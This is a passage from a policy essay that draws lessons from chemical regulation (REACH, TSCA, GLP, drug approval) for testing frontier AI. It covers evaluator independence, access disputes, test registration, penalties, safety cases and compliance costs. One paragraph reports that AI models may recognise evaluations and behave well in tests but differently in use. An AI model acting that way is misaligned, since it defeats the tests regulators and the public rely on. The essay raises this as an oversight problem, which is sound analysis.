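That same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation groups published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions are that a developer should not own its evaluators, do other significant business with them or tie their pay to their findings. Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic appear to break the condition on business. Several signatories run organisations that compete for this work, so they gain if others accept the conditions, but the conditions are sensible regardless.

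Nonprofits avoid direct payment, but this does not settle whether they are independent. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports, for example, that one of the lead investigators in the Hugging Face case is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials respond to the general charge that the field is small and that people from the leading companies are well placed to judge what models can do.

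The evaluators have a conflict-of-interest standard, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a developer from using the prospect of future access as leverage. This last gap seems the most serious, because an evaluator with no access has no work. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who come into its offices and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had published the four areas it wants outsiders to assess, so the company being tested also has a large say in the questions.

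Some of the sharpest commentators also sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord of 29 September calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from a rule that required accreditation. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor who also directs a consultancy, told Krywko that embedding auditors among staff was a recipe for "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, makes a similar point about auditors having desks among staff and joining them for Friday drinks. None of this makes them wrong, and Desai's description of the accord is easy to verify, but it is a reason to give less weight to their views on how much auditing is needed.

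### The model that Britain did not see

A government institute has no customers to please, but it depends on developers for access to their models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. Kelly (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did get access and that Anthropic had never before left the institute out (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute had reported an unwelcome finding about the previous version, Mythos 5, but nothing published connects that finding with the decision. The US government briefly restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June, which may have made Anthropic more cautious about foreign testers.

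Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until American officials had checked them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By then Anthropic had made its second refusal within a month, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the UK AI Security Institute would keep its early access. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

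A chemical firm that wants to sell in Europe must submit a dossier to ECHA, regardless of the US government's view. The British institute tests AI models by agreement, so it can lose access to the model it would most like to examine.

### What AI regulators could copy now

Study notification would be the easiest to adopt. Before testing whether a new model could help make a biological weapon, a developer would register the test with a regulator, giving the model version, the number of attempts, the tester and the score that would cause concern. The final report would have to account for every registered test, which would reveal any that the developer ran and dropped. New York's new office could perhaps ask for notification under its existing powers.

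A rule requiring tests to be registered before they are run would need a limit, because developers run automated tests all the time and officials couldn't review a register of every run. It could cover all tests by outsiders and any test a developer plans to use to decide whether a model is safe to release. A developer could still try a test privately and register it only once it knew the result. EFSA faces the same problem with informal pilot studies, but a rat study takes months and needs a laboratory that must file its own entry, while a developer can run a trial in an afternoon. Random inspection of developers' logs would help.

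Keeping the raw data would make such inspections possible. For AI, the raw data are the prompts, the full answers, the grading instructions and a record that identifies the exact model. Storing them costs very little compared with an archive of tissue slides. The EU's Code of Practice already makes developers keep records, but the American state laws do not mention test logs. Lawmakers could add a sentence requiring developers to keep the logs and to have staff from outside the testing team check each report against them, as GLP requires.

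Payment is harder to fix, but the Health Effects Institute in Boston offers a model. Since 1980 it has studied air pollution with money from both EPA and the motor industry, and neither funder controls its findings. A similar fund for AI could take fees from every large developer and assign the evaluators itself, so that no company could choose a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one. New York could collect for such a fund the way it does for its new office. Brundage and colleagues would add a body to accredit and discipline the auditors, like the one that has overseen the accountants of listed American companies since the Enron scandal.

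## Where chemicals and AI models differ

AI law could adopt registered tests, stored raw data and pooled fees with few changes. Other parts of chemical law depend on facts about chemicals or the firms that sell them, and some of those facts do not hold for AI.

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched all US federal agencies for case studies that might inform AI regulation. EPA scored nearly twice as high as any other agency. The score reflects factors such as how many restrictions an agency imposes, how many of its staff have doctorates and how heavily it fines large companies. It covers all of EPA, whose top-scoring regulation concerns air pollutants, so it is a reason to study the agency but not evidence that TSCA suits AI.

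### Few enough firms to check them all

For the last REACH deadline, in May 2018, 5,435 companies submitted 33,363 dossiers. ECHA finished the completeness checks in three months (ECHA, *REACH 2018 registration statistics*, 2018). Its compliance checks, in which staff read the content, cover only about 2,000 registrations a year. Frontier AI has far fewer firms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten in America. If ten developers each published four model reports a year, officials would have 40 to read.

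The approach used for chemicals is easier to apply to AI because there are few developers, and fines can be lower when every firm expects a check. Under the earlier penalty formula, a firm that skips a test costing *S* must face a penalty of at least *S*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches it. If the regulator reads every report and spots every gap, *p* is 1 and no penalty is needed, because the developer has to run the test anyway and saves nothing by skipping it.

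Reading every report does not guarantee spotting every gap, however. If officials notice a missing test only one time in five, *p* is 0.2 and the necessary penalty is 4*S*, the same as when ECHA checks a fifth of dossiers. The formula also leaves out time. A developer that skips a test can release its model sooner, and it keeps the profit from doing so, *V*, even if it has to run the test later. The penalty then removes the advantage only if

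*F* ≥ (*S*(1 − *p*) + *V*)/*p*,

which becomes *F* ≥ *V* when *p* is 1. A company with $500 million in revenue, the least that brings California's full duties, takes in about $42 million a month. If releasing a month early raises that month's sales by a tenth, *V* is about $4 million, or four times California's maximum fine for a violation.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly argues that large technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense. Drug makers have a stronger reason to comply because they cannot sell a drug until the regulator approves it. A check before release would have the same effect on AI developers. A developer that left out a test would have to delay its release and would lose *V*.

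The number of AI developers may not stay small. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on AI regulation, cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Carpenter (2024) warns in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the number of products to regulate could grow very rapidly if models begin to build new models. Supervising even a few large firms can also take many people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

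### A market rule needs a list

REACH names the required studies, and international guidelines set out how to do them, so ECHA can call a dossier incomplete without arguing about whether a missing study would have been useful. AI has no such list of required studies, which makes this approach much harder to transfer.

"No data, no market" combines a list of required data with a ban on selling without them. Without the list, a developer could file one weak evaluation and truthfully say it had submitted data. Officials could instead decide case by case how much evidence was enough, but then developers wouldn't know in advance how much they needed.

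The United States came close to the second arrangement in 2026. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House imposed export controls, and the company shut the models down for weeks before bringing them back with new safeguards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous or what made them safe enough. Cato also opposes drug-style approval for AI, but argues that such approval would at least tie decisions to specific risks and published reasons. Its criticism of the secrecy is sound whatever one thinks of regulation, because a developer cannot prepare evidence for a standard it has not seen.

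Writing the list is hard because AI has no equivalent of the established signs of toxicity. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that doctors know how to detect, measure and predict liver damage from drugs. They consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to drug-style approval for AI. Tests also tend to cover only the dangers their designers imagined. For example, the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

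Drug regulators often accept a substitute for the outcome they care about, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival. A test of whether an AI model can design a dangerous virus is also a substitute, in this case for real-world harm. Drug regulators can later compare tumour sizes with deaths, but the data that would validate the AI test would come from the harm regulators are trying to prevent.

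The EU could write the list through a committee of national officials, as it does when it amends REACH's annexes, through its standards bodies, or through the Code of Practice.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a separate list of release requirements for each model, based on how the US aviation authority certifies aircraft. While the developer trains the model, the regulator would set specific requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. This could keep up with new abilities, but the negotiation will be one-sided unless officials understand the model as well as the developer does. *Certified Safe* lists producing specific and comprehensive requirements as one of the proposal's five main challenges.

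Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes that an industry body write rules for AI under government supervision, as FINRA does for American stockbrokers. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and its supervising agency has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months. An AI body could replace an outdated evaluation in the same way. It could also require developers to run more tests before release if a model scores high on a test for biological risk.

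With perhaps a dozen members, all of them rich, such a body would always be at risk of writing tests that its own members could easily pass. Thomas would add independent directors, whistleblower protection and a government veto. Despite the risk, it seems right for lawmakers to set the subjects that tests must cover, which can stay the same for years, and for someone closer to the technology to update the tests.

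### A product that changes after the test

A molecule stays the same after testing, but a developer can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or give it more time to work on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some models reliably perform better on many tasks when given more time. They also explain that a "new" model is hard to define, because a rule that covers every small adjustment would be unworkable and a looser one could miss a dangerous change.

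Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Assessing each model alone can miss the combined danger, much as REACH can miss the dangers of chemical mixtures.

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that training might encourage models to behave well in tests and differently in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised evaluations. A clean result from such a model is weaker evidence than a clean rat study, which makes it harder to apply the lessons of chemical safety law to AI.

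Copying an AI model exactly is easy, so a regulator with access to the stored version could repeat the developer's own test on the identical product, without using animals. Some REACH registrants, by contrast, had tested the wrong material.

### Faster tests and slower officials

Some animal studies take more than a year. For the 2018 deadline, ECHA accepted 562 requests for more time from firms that did not have the required data ready. Many AI evaluations take hours or days, so developers have less excuse for late results. In this respect, a duty to test is easier to impose on AI developers than on chemical firms.

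Anthropic published its reports on the 5.1 and 5.2 models about ten weeks apart. EPA takes more than 500 days on average to review a new chemical, which is long enough for seven releases at that rate. An AI regulator whose reviewers worked at EPA's pace would either stop the industry or approve models after most people had stopped using them. It could avoid this by starting its review during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

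### Harm that spreads quickly

Many chemical harms develop slowly, so officials have time to act on early findings if firms report them. The delay also makes the benefits of a law hard to measure. In 2003 the European Commission estimated that REACH would bring health benefits of about €50 billion over 30 years and cost €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion to implement. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2018) found that nobody had estimated REACH's overall benefits since 2013, because attributing a fall in disease to one law was too difficult.

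A flaw in a widely used AI model could affect hundreds of millions of people at once. Reports of harm would then arrive too late, so AI law should rely more than chemical law does on evidence gathered before release. It would also be harder to tell whether AI law is working, because ten years without a catastrophe could be due to good rules or luck.

The contrast has exceptions. The Charleston leak reached people's taps within hours, and PFAS have spread around the world. Nobody can recall PFOS from people's blood, but developers can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, as Anthropic did in 2026. They cannot withdraw a model that users have downloaded or thieves have stolen. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an abandoned drug can sit on a shelf with little risk, while an unreleased model remains worth stealing. Applied to AI, chemical duties that begin with manufacture or sale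 would therefore start too late for some risks.

### Tests that cannot be public

Publishing the method for a rat study does little harm, and a firm cannot use it to train a solvent to pass. Published AI tests can reveal dangerous details or end up in a model's training data. A regulator could therefore publish a list of required tests with the subject, the format and the score that would cause concern, but it would have to keep many of the questions secret. This makes the approach used for chemicals harder to apply to AI, because the public could not check those tests as it can check a toxicology guideline, and the regulator would need much better security than a chemicals agency.

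### Drug approval, safety cases and regulating the company

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, defines drug-style approval as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse a product. Each makes the other more effective. Firms test more because the regulator is harder to convince than their own managers. Drug makers also earn most from their newest products, so they want a good reputation with the agency that will judge the next one. Frontier AI developers similarly depend on their newest models.

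Registration under REACH is not approval, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that full approval would suit AI yet. Approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, see that trials are happening and measure known risks, all of which are difficult with AI. Even the FDA struggles with follow-up after approval. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. That is a bad sign for AI, because so much can change after release.

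Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI models. American drug law began in 1906 without a power to refuse new drugs, and Congress added one in 1938. AI regulators might likewise learn from registration and reporting rules before adopting stricter ones. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harm might happen before regulators have learned enough.

A safety case gives the developer more freedom. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation already use them, partly because fixed design rules did not push firms to think about safety as a whole. Buhl and colleagues sketch one whose objective is that a model has less than a one in ten million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer chooses the evidence, so the method does not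 go out of date. The regulator assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces it otherwise.

The record of REACH suggests caution about safety cases. A safety case resembles a dossier made up entirely of read-across and waivers, which the German reviewers often could not reach a conclusion on. Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because few people can write or review them well. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little evidence of their effect. Requiring a short list of tests to support the argument would give reviewers results to check.

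Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their illustrative rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into advanced AI. It would avoid disputes over what counts as a new model, since the developer would report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or using. It would also cover risks that no test of a model can find, such as a disloyal employee or a stolen training method. Because spending triggers the duties, a developer could not escape them by avoiding tests. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would discourage testing, as the duty to report bad findings does in chemical law.

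A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related firms as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous abilities might spread to firms far below the threshold. A gram of poison is equally toxic whoever makes it, which is why chemical law starts with the substance. The American state laws already mix the approaches, with one threshold for computing power and another for revenue. That seems better than choosing one, as long as small developers of very capable models still have some duty to test them.

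### What data duties cost small firms

Critics of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, argued that only large companies could afford to comply with it. REACH offers evidence on this. For the 2013 deadline, registration cost an average of €153,000 per substance and €69,000 per registrant, according to the European Commission. Small and medium-sized firms paid 5 to 25 per cent more than large ones, depending on the tonnage. Large firms had more practice, and some had built software to collect information from their customers.

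Almost a third of the companies surveyed said that the withdrawal of a substance over registration costs had affected them. Most of these substances were low-volume, low-margin speciality chemicals. Nearly a third of the companies had moved research staff to compliance work, but 23 per cent had used the knowledge they gained to launch new products or services. The Commission found no major harm across the EU as a whole.

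According to ECHA, small and medium-sized firms made 19 per cent of the registrations for the 2013 deadline and 16 per cent for the 2018 one. Their share fell even though the later deadline covered the smallest volumes, which might have been expected to raise it. The figures leave out firms that gave up. 3E, which sells compliance services, reports that ECHA suggested some firms may have decided a chemical was not worth registering. The evidence shows that REACH put small firms at a disadvantage, but not that it drove large numbers of them out.

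Small firms should be at less of a disadvantage at the frontier of AI. Thomas argues that compliance costs are no real barrier when a model costs billions of dollars to train. A $5 million testing programme would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million model and 0.5 per cent to that of a $1 billion one. The disadvantage will grow as training gets cheaper if lawmakers leave computing thresholds where they are and do not exempt small firms.

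Joint registration under REACH limits the burden on firms by letting them share test results. AI developers cannot do this, because results for one model do not establish the risks of another. But they could share the tests, and a public institute could run them for developers too small to employ their own specialists.
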